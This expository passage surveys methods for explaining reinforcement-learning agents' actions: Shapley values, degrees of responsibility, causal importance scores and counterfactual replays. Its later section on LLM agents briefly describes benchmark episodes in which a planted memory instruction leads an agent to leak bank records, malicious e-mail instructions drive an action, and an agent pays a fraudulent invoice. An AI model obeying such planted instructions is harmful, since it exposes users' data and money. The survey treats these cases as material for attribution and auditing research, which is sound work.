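Shapley values differ from the degree of responsibility in that they satisfy efficiency. If all three parties vote in favour, a party's vote matters only after one other party switches sides. Each party therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and these degrees add up to 3/2, while the Shapley values add up to 1.

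### Three things to explain

Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. It has three targets, each with its own game between the features:

- **Behaviour** is the probability that the agent takes a particular action in the current state.
- **Outcome** is the return the agent can expect to obtain from that state.
- **Prediction** is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

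Shapley values for actions, results and predictions all need a value v(C) for when only the features in C are known. A policy picks actions for complete states, so it doesn't define what the agent would do when some features are hidden. Training a new agent on only the known features would produce a different policy, which might bear little resemblance to the original. Replacing a hidden feature with a special "unknown" value doesn't work either, because the agent was never trained on that value.

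Beechey and colleagues use an average instead. They take all the states that match the known features, weight each by how often the agent visits it, and average the policy's action probabilities:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | known features) × π(s′, a)

Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s′. The paper proves that, of all policies that see only the known features, this one is closest to the original in mean squared error. Predictions use the same average, with value estimates in place of action probabilities.

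For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return if the agent follows this averaged policy every time it visits the state being explained, and its normal policy everywhere else. Any loss of return therefore comes from acting with less information in that one state.

### A car that follows road signs

In the paper's main example, a car navigates by road signs that show an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the car turns left and reaches its destination. The reward is -1 for each turn and 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would have led to the destination by an equally long route. A wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

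The car makes half its decisions at each junction, so with the whole sign hidden it would turn right with probability 1/2. Either feature identifies the junction, so revealing the arrow or the distance raises the probability of the correct turn to 1. The arrow adds 1/2 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value for behaviour is the average, 1/4. The distance has the same value.

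| Target | First junction: arrow | First junction: distance | Second junction: arrow | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sign determined which way the car turned at the first junction, but the outcome values there are 0 because the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, a car that could not see the sign would turn at random and get 9 or −1, an average of 4. The two features share the difference of 5 between 9 and this average.

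For predictions, an observer who does not know which junction the car has reached expects a return of 8.5. Knowing either part of the first sign lowers that estimate to 8, and knowing either part of the second raises it to 9.

Outcome values can be negative too, since true but incomplete information can mislead. In another of the paper's examples, an agent on a small grid should move north. When its position is hidden, it moves north with probability 6/7 and its expected return is 6.83. If it knows only its y-coordinate, it confuses its position with a neighbouring one more often, so the probability falls to 2/3 and the expected return to 6.5. The y-coordinate gets a value of about −0.17 and the x-coordinate 0.33.

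### Why a value estimate does not explain the return

At the first junction, both features have a prediction value of −0.25, although nothing on the sign affects what the car earns there. This can happen because the prediction calculation hides features from whoever makes the forecast, while the agent acts as before. The outcome calculation instead hides them from the agent, which may then act differently.

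Outcome and prediction values differ even more in noughts and crosses. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is 0 from every state. In one position, the agent loses unless it blocks a line. The opponent's two marks on that line have the highest outcome values, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. Every square has a prediction value of 0, because the predicted return is 0 whatever the board looks like.

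The two kinds of value can also have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue has a large positive outcome value because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its prediction value is strongly negative because a clue of zero correct letters would have revealed the code, so the agent could have expected a better score.

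Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function, so in SVERL's terms they explained predictions. Their scores can show which features are associated with a high prediction, but may be badly misleading as explanations of the agent's actions or return.

Prediction values can still give a useful hint about what to change. In a dice game in the same paper, the agent tries to get a total of at least 10 and may re-roll either die. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a prediction value of −0.22 and the 6 has 0.23, and the best policy re-rolls the 3. In all 36 combinations, the best policy re-rolls exactly the dice with negative prediction values, but this isn't guaranteed in other tasks.

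### The braking car again

The car from the previous section brakes if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. Suppose the light is equally likely to be red or green, and there is independently a 1/2 chance that a pedestrian is on the road. With both features hidden, the car brakes in three of the four equally likely combinations, so v(no features) is 3/4. Suppose the light is in fact red and a pedestrian is on the road. Knowing either fact makes braking certain, so knowing both adds nothing.

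The light adds 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/8. The pedestrian's is also 1/8. The two values sum to 1/4, which is the difference between certain braking (1) and the average (3/4).

The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each, because one other change would make either feature decisive. The degree does not depend on how common that change is or how often the car brakes. The Shapley value measures how much a feature raises the probability of braking above its usual level, and if the car already brakes three times out of four, the features can raise it only a little. If red lights and pedestrians each occurred only one time in ten, the car would brake 19 per cent of the time and each feature's Shapley value would be 0.405, but its degree of responsibility would still be 1/2.

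Shapley values suit someone who wants to know what made this moment different from an average one, but the degree of responsibility is better for a passenger asking whether the car would have stopped anyway.

MeanRESP also gives each feature 1/8, but this is a coincidence, as the same car shows when the road is clear.

| Situation | Feature | Degree of responsibility | MeanRESP | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
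| Red light, pedestrian present | Light | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Red light, pedestrian present | Pedestrian | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Red light, road clear | Light | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Red light, road clear | No pedestrian | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |

The clear road gets a negative Shapley value because it made braking less likely. The other two measures have no negative scores, so they don't distinguish a feature that made the action less likely from one that had no effect on it.

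The Shapley values add up to 1/4 in both situations, the same as the MeanRESP score of the light and the pedestrian taken as a pair. Both numbers are the share of combinations in which the car would not have braked.

### How far MeanRESP and Shapley values disagree

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* describes responsibility as a "distance-weighted Shapley value". If the sampled version of MeanRESP draws contingencies of every size equally often, its expected score for a single feature is a Shapley value with two modifications. It divides each term by 1 + k, so hypothetical states further from the real one count less. It also drops every term in which the contingency alone changes the action.

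The paper concludes from this that a feature's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility score. The proof works only if the feature never counts against the action. The clear road is a counterexample because its Shapley value is −1/8 and its responsibility score is 0.

The paper's experiments compared the methods' outputs directly, using the same 60 states from each of four tasks as the comparison between the two versions of MeanRESP. Each method produced a list of the highest-scoring features: one for blackjack, two for Taxi, four for Lunar Lander and seven for highway driving. The contents of the lists differed by about 10 to 20 per cent on average, or roughly one feature in a list of seven.

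In some tasks, the two versions of MeanRESP correlated less with each other than with the Shapley values. Choosing a definition of cause can therefore matter as much as choosing between responsibility and Shapley values. The two versions were closer to each other in the size of their scores, as one would expect from the division by 1 + k. All the methods compared were approximate, so sampling error may explain some of the disagreement. The experiment also had no correct answer to compare the methods with, so it cannot show which list a user should trust.

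### What to put in place of a hidden feature

Suppose one car reads only the arrow on a road sign, and another accepts either the arrow or the distance. They always make the same turns on real signs, but behave differently if half the sign is covered. Beechey and colleagues calculate the Shapley values at the first junction from how each car actually behaves when part of the sign is hidden. For the car that reads only arrows, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance 0. For the other car, each gets 0.25.

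SVERL's standard average gives 0.25 to each feature for both cars. It uses only states that the car visits, and in those the distance always reveals which way the arrow points. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to know which features the policy uses, because a feature it never uses can get as much credit as the one that determines its actions.

The usual alternative is to draw the hidden values from all visited states, whether or not they fit the known values. This gives the correct 0.5 and 0 for the car that reads only arrows. But it also tests the policy on a left arrow with a distance of 10 miles, a sign that does not exist. MeanRESP has the same problem with states that cannot occur.

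Beechey and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a policy's reaction to an impossible state has no clear meaning. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so features with no influence are rare. The second argument is weaker, because a network might rely almost entirely on the arrow and hardly at all on the distance, and the standard average would still give them equal credit. The framework works with either rule, and the researchers stress that users must know which one produced their numbers.

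The alternative to the standard average is closer to responsibility in the sense of causal contribution, because it changes the policy's inputs directly. The standard average measures how informative a feature is about the action. Beechey and colleagues warn that their values do not reveal causal mechanisms, and suggest combining SVERL with an existing method that uses a causal model of the features. If one feature fully determines another, that method gives the credit to the first rather than splitting it between them.

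### Crediting one feature at a time

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed and colleagues also object that systems like SHAP score each feature individually and do not capture the effect of changing several at once.

This criticism is only partly fair. The formula goes through every coalition, so a feature that matters only in combination with another still gets credit. But the final number doesn't show whether the credit came from the feature alone or from a combination. For example, a robot might turn right when two switches are in the same position and left otherwise, with all four combinations equally likely. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict the turn, but the two together determine it. If the robot turns right, each switch gets a Shapley value of 0.25. The arrow and the distance on the road sign also get 0.25 each, although either one alone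 determines the turn.

Printing v(C) for the most important coalitions would show the difference. A user can also treat several features as a single player, but must choose the grouping beforehand. MeanRESP can score any set of features, though the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

A developer also cannot find out which features matter to a policy in general by averaging the behaviour values over all the states the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always 0 for every feature and action. For instance, the arrow contributes 0.25 to a right turn at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Prediction values also average 0, but outcome values do not, and the arrow's average there is 1.25. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether that figure means anything useful.

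The values are also easy to misread. In an earlier paper on the Taxi task, the same researchers accidentally swapped the contributions of the x- and y-coordinates and considered only some of the coalitions when discussing the result. They recommend user studies of how people interpret the values. So far they have demonstrated SVERL on examples whose answers a reader can check by reasoning through the game.

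### Why this action and not another

People often ask for an explanation with an alternative in mind, such as why the car turned left and not right. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, divide up the value gap between the best action a* and an alternative a:

ΔQ = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

A feature with a high value in this calculation favours a* over a. A second version, for questions that don't specify an alternative, averages the gap over all the actions. This average includes a*, whose gap is 0, so with four actions the result is three quarters of the average over the other three. Two more versions compare the values of the states that the actions lead to, which leaves out the immediate reward. Shi and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks, GridWorld, FrozenLake and Taxi, and considered only fully trained policies.

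They object that the original SVERL, published in 2023, could not explain why an agent preferred one action to another. The linearity of Shapley values narrows the difference between the approaches. If both actions' Q-values are explained using the same rule for hidden features, a feature's Shapley value for the gap between them is its Shapley value for one action minus its Shapley value for the other. A method that explains Q-values with Shapley values can therefore also explain the gap between them.

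Q-values are forecasts, so these scores belong with SVERL's predictions. Suppose someone applies SVERL's average to the road signs and asks why the car turned right at the first junction. The Q-value of turning right minus that of turning left is 0 there and −10 at the second junction, so it averages −5. Knowing that the car is at the first junction raises this difference from −5 to 0, and the arrow and the distance each get a score of 2.5. But both turns were equally good, and both features have an outcome value of 0.

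### Approximating the values for larger agents

An exact calculation has to consider 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, and each may require an average over all the states. The largest example in the SVERL paper is a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. Explaining a single state of this game involves 65,536 coalitions and up to 11.5 billion terms, which Beechey and colleagues regard as close to the limit for exact calculation.

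*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which uses trained models to approximate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. Sampling random coalitions would also work, but the sampling would have to start again for every state and after every change to the policy. A trained model can produce values for any state and keep learning along with the agent.

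The first model estimates v(C). It receives a state in which an impossible value marks each hidden feature, and it learns to predict the probability that the real policy gives to an action. Many states look the same once some features are hidden, so the model cannot match the policy's probability in all of them. It minimizes squared error by predicting the average probability across those states, which is v(C).

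The second model outputs the Shapley values φ̂ᵢ of all features at once. During training, the program draws a coalition C at random, usually a very small or a very large one, and reduces the squared error

[v(C) − v(no features) − Σ φ̂ᵢ]²

where the sum covers the features in C. Afterwards it adds the same amount to every feature's value so that the total satisfies the efficiency axiom.

In the braking car example, the model's values would be wrong without this last step. With a red light and a pedestrian, the only coalitions to draw are the light alone and the pedestrian alone, and each raises v from 3/4 to 1. The model therefore learns 1/4 for each feature, a total of 1/2. The correct total is 1/4, so the program subtracts 1/8 from each feature's value, which leaves the correct value of 1/8 for each.

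Outcomes are harder to explain, because every combination of a state and a coalition gives the agent a slightly different policy with its own expected return. FastSVERL trains one value function that takes the state to be explained and the coalition as extra inputs, instead of solving 2ⁿ separate learning problems for every state. Training on data from earlier policies avoids new runs, but that data may contain few examples of how the altered policy acts.

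Beechey and Şimşek prove that the behaviour values are exact for every state the agent visits if the models are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. In practice, training may not find that solution, and any error in the first model carries over to the second. The final correction makes the total right, but individual features can still have the wrong shares. The paper also presents an extension that, according to preliminary findings, halves the amount of computation and makes the estimates more accurate.

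### Agents with images and many actions

An agent playing an Atari game receives pixels rather than a ready-made list of features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, an earlier method that used Shapley values to build a simpler copy of a policy but was limited to small states and two actions. In ReShap, a neural network first compresses four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers. The trained agent then plays 1,000 episodes, and SHAP scores the contribution of each number to each action. Finally, ReShap fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the recorded states and actions, each a copy of the policy that people can read.

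Qian and colleagues tested this with three learning algorithms on two Atari games and one physics simulation. They report that the copies remained competitive with the original agents. Decision trees generally did best, and linear regression was the weakest in most settings. The Shapley values only help people interpret the copies and aren't used to choose their training data, so a copy's good score in the game is no evidence that the attributions are correct.

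For a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in a given state, ReShap's formula averages the numbers of the actions. If an agent takes action 1 in half of the matching states and action 3 in the other half, the average is action 2, which it may never take. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier uses of SHAP for this reason and explain the probability of each action separately. ReShap has a second formula that does the same for policies with action probabilities. This formula is safer because game programmers number actions arbitrarily, and it also works for deterministic policies if their actions are given probabilities of 0 and 1.

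The 16 numbers also have no names, so a high score for one means little to a player until someone works out what on the screen it stands for. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of the three algorithms produced an agent that took the same action throughout the recorded episodes. Its Shapley values were close to 0, as the nullity axiom requires, because no feature affected what the agent did.

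## Tracing a present action to earlier states

Scores for state features explain an action in terms of the state in which the agent took it, but people often want an explanation that includes earlier states. An irrigation system may water a field heavily today because of a dry spell last week. A blackjack player may draw a card now because an earlier card was low.

### Why the past seems not to matter

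In a Markov decision process, the policy depends only on the current state. If two episodes reach the same state by different routes, the agent chooses each action with the same probability in both. Statisticians say that the current state screens off the past, meaning that once you know the current state, knowing earlier states doesn't help you predict the action.

Earlier states can still cause a present action. For example, suppose a delivery robot checks its parcel at the second checkpoint only if it skipped the check at the first. To follow this rule, it needs a state feature that records whether it has already checked. If an intervention cancels the first check and later events follow normally, the record changes and the robot checks at the second checkpoint. If the intervention also keeps the record at "checked", the robot still skips the second check. The first check therefore has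 no direct effect on the second decision, but it has a total effect, which includes effects through the states in between.

Earlier states can also affect a present action through the agent's memory. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that observe only part of the state and maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each state they might be in. An observation from ten steps earlier can still affect that belief after all other traces of it have gone, so a causal model of such an agent has to include the belief as a variable. Other agents receive recent observations again at every step. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats each feature of the state as a sequence of past and present values, so an earlier value is part of the current state and can affect the action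 directly.

### Unrolling the causal graph

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning*, measure the total effect of an earlier feature or action on the current action. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph for one time step. Its arrows run between features of the same state, from the features to the action, and from one step's features and action to the next step's features.
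2. Fit an equation for each variable to recorded episodes. Each has the form V = f(direct causes of V) + U, where U is noise.
3. Make a copy of the graph for every time step that the explanation should cover, and link the copies in order.
4. Find the noise values for the episode in question by subtracting each equation's prediction from what actually happened.
5. Change one feature at one earlier step by a small amount δ. Keep the noise values and recompute everything that follows, up to the current action.

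If the action was a and the recomputed action is a′, the importance of the feature is

w = |a′ − a| / δ.

The final score averages the scores for an increase and a decrease of the same size. The altered episode keeps the same random noise as the real one, as in the replays of Triantafyllou and colleagues.

The irrigation test shows how importance fades with time. The policy sets the day's water from the humidity H, the crop weight C and the solar radiation D:

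irrigation = (D² − 0.4H) × (1.6C + 0.2) / 0.6

Today's humidity is 0.3 times yesterday's plus 0.7 times today's precipitation. On the day that Wang and colleagues analyse, H is 0.12, C is 0.44 and D is 0.70, so the policy supplies 0.67 units of water. Raising today's humidity by 0.1 would reduce this by 0.06, so today's humidity scores 0.60. Raising yesterday's humidity by 0.1 raises today's by 0.03, so yesterday's humidity scores 0.18 and the previous day's 0.05. Today's precipitation scores 0.42, although it is not an input to the policy. These scores are calculated from the simulation's equations and omit small effects through crop weight, whereas Wang and colleagues fitted a neural network to 1,000 episodes.

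They report that humidity scores higher under their method than under one that ignores links between features, because humidity also affects crop weight, which in turn affects irrigation. By the simulation's equations, however, raising humidity by 0.1 changes irrigation by 0.06 directly and by less than 0.01 through crop weight. A large gap between the two methods would therefore probably come from errors in the fitted network.

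The importance scores show what led to an action, but an explanation can also describe what the action was for. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, follow the arrows from an action to every future reward it can influence. For the irrigation system, that would give "it watered the field to increase the crop's weight, and so the harvest".

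### A car, a card game and a spacecraft

In the collision avoidance test, a car has to reach an obstacle as fast as possible and stop just in front of it. The best policy accelerates fully until the remaining distance D falls to a threshold, then brakes fully. (The paper's formula swaps these two cases, but its text is clear.) The state also contains the speed and the distance X from the start. Only the current D, the current X and the previous X ever score above 0. All three peak at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches to braking.

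The previous D, the measured distance to the obstacle, scores 0, although on a track of known length it carries the same information as the previous X. In the graph, X determines D, and the next X follows from the previous X, so changing the previous D affects nothing later. A modeller who treated D as the basic variable would get the opposite result for the same car. The previous speed also scores 0, presumably because a different speed over one short time step hardly changes the car's position.

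Blackjack exposes a weakness of the score itself. The state consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The player can only draw or stick, and one point more or less in the total rarely changes which of these the policy picks. The player's total therefore scores 0 at most steps, although it is obviously central to the decision. Wang and colleagues add a second score for such cases, based on Q-values:

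w_Q = |Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)| / δ

Here s′ and a′ are the state and action after the change. This score was used to trace the fourth action of a game back through the earlier steps. The player's total and the dealer's card were about equally important at every step, since an extra point early in the game is usually still there later. Earlier actions were more important the closer they were to the fourth.

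That last result is hard to interpret. Sticking ends the game, so the actions before the fourth must all have been draws. The fitted equations still return a fourth action if the player sticks earlier, although no recorded game can have continued after a stick.

The Q-value score can also pick out a feature that doesn't affect the agent's choice of action. In an example from the paper's appendix, the reward is 100S₂ + aS₁, and the agent chooses a between −1 and 1. The best choice depends only on the sign of S₁, but S₂ has a much larger effect on the Q-value. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the action-based score by default. But if S₁ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, that score is 0 for both features, because changing S₁ by 0.1 doesn't reverse its sign. A score based on the difference between the Q-values of a = 1 and a = −1, which is 2S₁, would correctly pick out S₁.

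In Lunar Lander, the scores over one landing had three peaks, which Wang and colleagues match to three phases. During free fall, the craft's angle, rotation and sideways speed mattered most. Vertical speed became more important as the craft slowed its descent, and sideways position and speed mattered most at touchdown. The previous step's features scored much like the current ones because the steps are short. During the descent, however, the previous angle tended to score higher than the current angle. The phases make sense, but Wang and colleagues identified them after seeing the scores, and a single landing cannot show how often such an account would be right.

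### Total effects compared with direct effects

Wang and colleagues compare their scores with those of a saliency method, which changes one input to the policy, holds the others fixed and records how much the action changes. They are too harsh in calling such methods associational and saying that they capture correlations, because changing an input and rerunning the policy is also an intervention. It measures the input's direct effect, while the causal graph adds the effects that pass through other features.

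A three-feature example in the paper shows how far a feature's direct effect on an action can differ from its total effect. The second feature is S₂ = 2S₁ plus noise, and the action is S₁ − 2S₂² + 3S₃ plus noise. With the paper's values (S₁ = 0.50 and S₂ = 0.86), a small increase in S₁ directly raises the action by 1 per unit of S₁. But it also raises S₂, which lowers the action by 6.88 per unit of S₁, so the total effect is a decrease of 5.88. The causal score is 5.88 without the sign, so a user cannot see that the direction has reversed.

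An engineer who wants to know which sensor the car's policy relies on needs the direct effect, which the saliency method correctly scores as 0 for X. Someone who asks whether the car would have braked at a different point on the track needs the total effect. In Lunar Lander, the two methods gave similar results except for the craft's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground.

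Neither method handles back-up causes. The car that brakes for a red light and a pedestrian would still brake if only one of them changed, so both features would get an action-based importance of 0. This happens because the score is a graded but-for test without contingencies. A version closer to the degree of responsibility would have to change several earlier features together, and the number of earlier features grows with each step back.

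### What the importance scores assume

The method takes the causal graph as given. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing it from knowledge of the task or using an algorithm that infers it from data. If an arrow is missing, the method misses every effect that passes through it. Arrows between features of the same state help to avoid impossible states. For example, a change to X also updates D, so the two distances still add up to the length of the track. However, a change to D does not update X, so some impossible states can still occur.

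The noise also has to be additive, so that subtraction recovers it. Blackjack breaks this assumption. Suppose a player holds 14, with an ace counted as 11, and draws an 8. The total would be 22, which is over 21, so the ace drops to 1 and the new total is 12. If the player had held 13 instead, the same card would have made 21. But even a perfectly fitted equation with additive noise predicts a total of about 12, and the agent would probably act differently on 12 than on 21. When the noise isn't additive, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging over the noise values that fit the observations, or training a generative model to represent the noise.

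Errors in the fitted equations also distort the scores. When the explanation covers many steps, each equation receives the output of earlier ones, so small errors can accumulate. The method uses the same equations at every step, which fails if the environment changes during the episode. Wang and colleagues propose reporting the uncertainty of each score, but they have not yet implemented this. They also doubt that their models can handle images, which contain too many interacting variables.

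The scores depend on δ. If δ is too small, changing an important feature by that amount may not change the action, so the feature gets a score of 0. In the collision test, a larger δ produced scores above 0 over more time steps but lowered the peak. The peak fell because the car can only switch between full acceleration and full braking, and the formula divides this fixed difference by δ. Scores for different values of δ are therefore not comparable, although dividing each set by its highest score helps. The paper gives δ as 0.1 of a feature's range when describing the irrigation and collision tests but as 0.01 in its sensitivity analysis.

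### Agents that read their whole history

The question of earlier causes takes a different form for an agent built on a large language model. Such an agent receives instructions in text, calls tools such as an e-mail program, reads the results and decides what to do next. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write its policy as a function of the history

Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

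where each o is an observation and each a is an action, which can be a tool call or a step of reasoning. If the history counts as the state, the process still has the Markov property, but the current state no longer screens off anything that the history contains. A message from fifty steps ago can affect the action directly, as well as through everything the agent did in response to it.

Their method replays the history one component at a time and measures how probable the agent's actual action becomes. The score of component i is its gain:

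gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

An e-mail that raises an action's probability from 2 to 80 per cent has a gain of log 40, or about 3.7. The gains add up to the total change in log-probability from the first component to the last. They resemble Shapley values calculated for only the order in which the components occurred.

The method then scores each sentence within the most influential components by how much less likely the action becomes without it and how likely the action is with that sentence alone. In one test, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

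Qian, Wang and colleagues tested the sentence scores on eight constructed episodes. In 94 per cent of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked, compared with 81 per cent for a method that removes one sentence at a time. These figures correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may come from two passages. The annotators marked the sentences they thought had influenced the model, which may not be the ones that actually influenced it.

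### A benchmark for tracing agents' actions

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with 1,351 episodes from three existing collections of agent tasks. The action to explain is a step towards the user's goal in 409 episodes, an unsafe action in 532 and a refusal to do something unsafe in 410. Episodes have up to 97 components, and the cause can come up to 23 components before the action.

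The annotation treats one "primary" component of each episode as the root cause. Unsafe actions may also have an attack chain, the steps through which a harmful influence spread, and an execution chain, the steps that carried out the harm. In one episode, an instruction in the agent's stored memory is the primary cause of a leak of bank records, and the tool calls between the instruction and the leak form the execution chain.

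A language model helped produce these labels. Software checked their format and order, a language model reviewed their content, and labels that failed either check went back for correction. The paper's list of contributions also mentions human review, but its description of the procedure does not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some episodes have other plausible explanations.

They tested two simple methods, incremental attribution and leave-one-out attribution. Incremental attribution uses the gains described above. Leave-one-out attribution removes one component from the full history and measures how far the action's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) falls. The table gives the share of episodes in which each method ranked the primary component first. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often a rule that always picks the component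 just before the action would be right.

| Action to explain | Episodes scored | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Preceding component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the user's goal | 409 | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Overall, incremental attribution does no better than the rule, which needs no access to the model, and it does far worse for refusals. This may be because early components, such as the general instructions, make any fluent reply more probable. Leave-one-out beats the rule for every type of action, but by only 8 percentage points for steps towards the user's goal. Chen and colleagues describe these steps as consistently the easiest to attribute, but this holds only for the incremental method.

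Both methods do worse when the cause is further back. For refusals, leave-one-out finds the primary component in 95 per cent of cases when it comes just before the action and in 45 per cent when anything comes between them. For steps towards the user's goal, the share falls from 100 to 12 per cent, although the nearby cases are trivial because they have only two candidates.

Leave-one-out likely ranks early components too low because later ones screen them off. When it removes the user's request, it keeps the tool calls and reasoning that the request led to. These often show what the user wanted, so the action remains probable without the request. The method therefore measures a component's direct effect, with the later history held fixed. The results for chains fit this explanation. In the three collections, leave-one-out places 64 to 90 per cent of the execution chain's components among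 its top three, but only 21 to 29 per cent of the attack chain's, which lie further upstream. Measuring the total effect would require removing the component and having the agent redo every later step, with new tool results where its calls change.

Repeated information causes a similar problem. Suppose two e-mails contain the same malicious instruction and either alone would have been enough to cause the action. Leave-one-out gives both e-mails a score near 0, just as neither of the robot's checks counts as a cause under the but-for test. Incremental attribution gives nearly all the credit to whichever e-mail came first. Each e-mail would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

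*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) proposes starting from an auditor's question in ordinary language, then looking for the parts of the history that bear on it and the steps that connect them to the action. The paper objects to searching for a single primary component. For example, if an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the user's request to settle all open bills may explain why it made a payment at all. But an auditor who wants to know where the money went needs the invoice, which supplied the account number.

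## Replaying an episode to find the decisions responsible for its outcome

When a robot loses a parcel, the parcel's owner wants to know which of the robot's decisions caused the loss. A program can test a decision by going back to it, changing it and running the rest of the episode again. Unlike leave-one-out attribution, this replay includes how the robot and its surroundings would have reacted to the different decision.

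### Keeping the same chance events

A full replay takes four steps:

1. Record every state and action of the episode.
2. Work out which chance events could have produced this record.
3. Change one or more decisions by hand.
4. Run the episode again under the same chance events and let the policy choose all the other actions.

Suppose the delivery robot drives down a corridor whose floor is wet one day in five. It loses the parcel only if it drives fast on a wet floor. It also has a horn, which has no effect on the parcel. One day it sounds the horn, drives fast and loses the parcel, so the floor must have been wet. The program replays that day with the floor still wet. If it changes only the horn, so that the robot doesn't sound it, the robot still loses the parcel. If it changes only the speed, so that the robot drives slowly, the parcel arrives. The decision to drive fast was therefore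 responsible for the loss, and the decision to sound the horn was not.

If the replay drew new chance events, sounding the horn would look harmful. A robot that drives fast without sounding its horn delivers the parcel in 80 per cent of runs, because the floor is usually dry. Compared with the actual loss, silencing the horn would seem to raise the chance of delivery from 0 to 80 per cent, but the whole improvement comes from redrawing whether the floor is dry.

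The record often does not show which chance events occurred. Suppose the latch on the parcel box also fails in one run out of ten, whatever the floor is like, and the robot then loses the parcel at any speed. After a loss at high speed, the probability that the latch held is 64 per cent, by Bayes' rule. This is also the probability that driving slowly would have saved the parcel, but on a new run, driving slowly succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

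In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) handle this uncertainty by sampling. Their program samples many possible sets of chance events according to their probability given the record, calculates the degrees of responsibility for each set and averages the results. Only actions can be part of a contingency in their framework, so the decision to drive fast has degree 1 if the latch held and 0 if it failed, with an average of 0.64.

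### Several models of chance fit the same data

The corridor example assumes that the robot would have met the same floor at either speed. Success rates alone cannot confirm this, as the earlier coin-flip example showed. Suppose action A succeeds half the time and action B 70 per cent of the time, and the agent took A and failed. The probability that B would have succeeded depends on how the outcomes of the two actions are correlated.

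| Model of chance | Probability that B would have succeeded |
|---|---|
| One random draw decides both, and luck that helps A also helps B | 40% |
| Each action has its own random draw | 70% |
| One random draw decides both, and luck that helps A hurts B | 100% |

All three models fit the success rates of 50 and 70 per cent.

The Gumbel-Max models that Triantafyllou and colleagues use are a way of making this choice for events with any number of outcomes. Each possible next state s′ gets a random number U(s′) from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the highest value of

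log P(s, a, s′) + U(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ from state s with action a. A replay keeps the random numbers and changes only the probabilities. A different state can then replace the observed one only if the new action has made it more likely relative to the observed one. In the example, this gives the 40 per cent of the first row. It also guarantees that if A had succeeded, B would have succeeded too. That is reasonable for a robot that meets the same floor either way.

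### Agents that react to one another

Replaying an episode with different actions shows what would have happened, but someone still has to decide which changes count as causes. This is hardest when agents react to earlier actions, because changing one action also changes the later ones. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two conditions for such cases.

Under the first condition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent had the same information when it took that action as it would have in the replay. The robot from the earlier example checks its parcel at the second checkpoint only if it skipped the first check. Suppose it checks at the first checkpoint, skips the second check, and the parcel arrives. To make the robot lose the parcel, the program has to cancel the first check and also stop the robot from checking at the second checkpoint. Under the but-for test, the cause of the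 safe arrival is therefore a pair of actions, checking at the first checkpoint and skipping at the second. But it is odd to say that skipping a check helped to save the parcel. In the replay, the robot reaches the second checkpoint knowing that it has not checked yet, so its information differs from what it had in the original episode. The condition therefore moves the skipped check into the contingency and leaves the first check alone as the cause.

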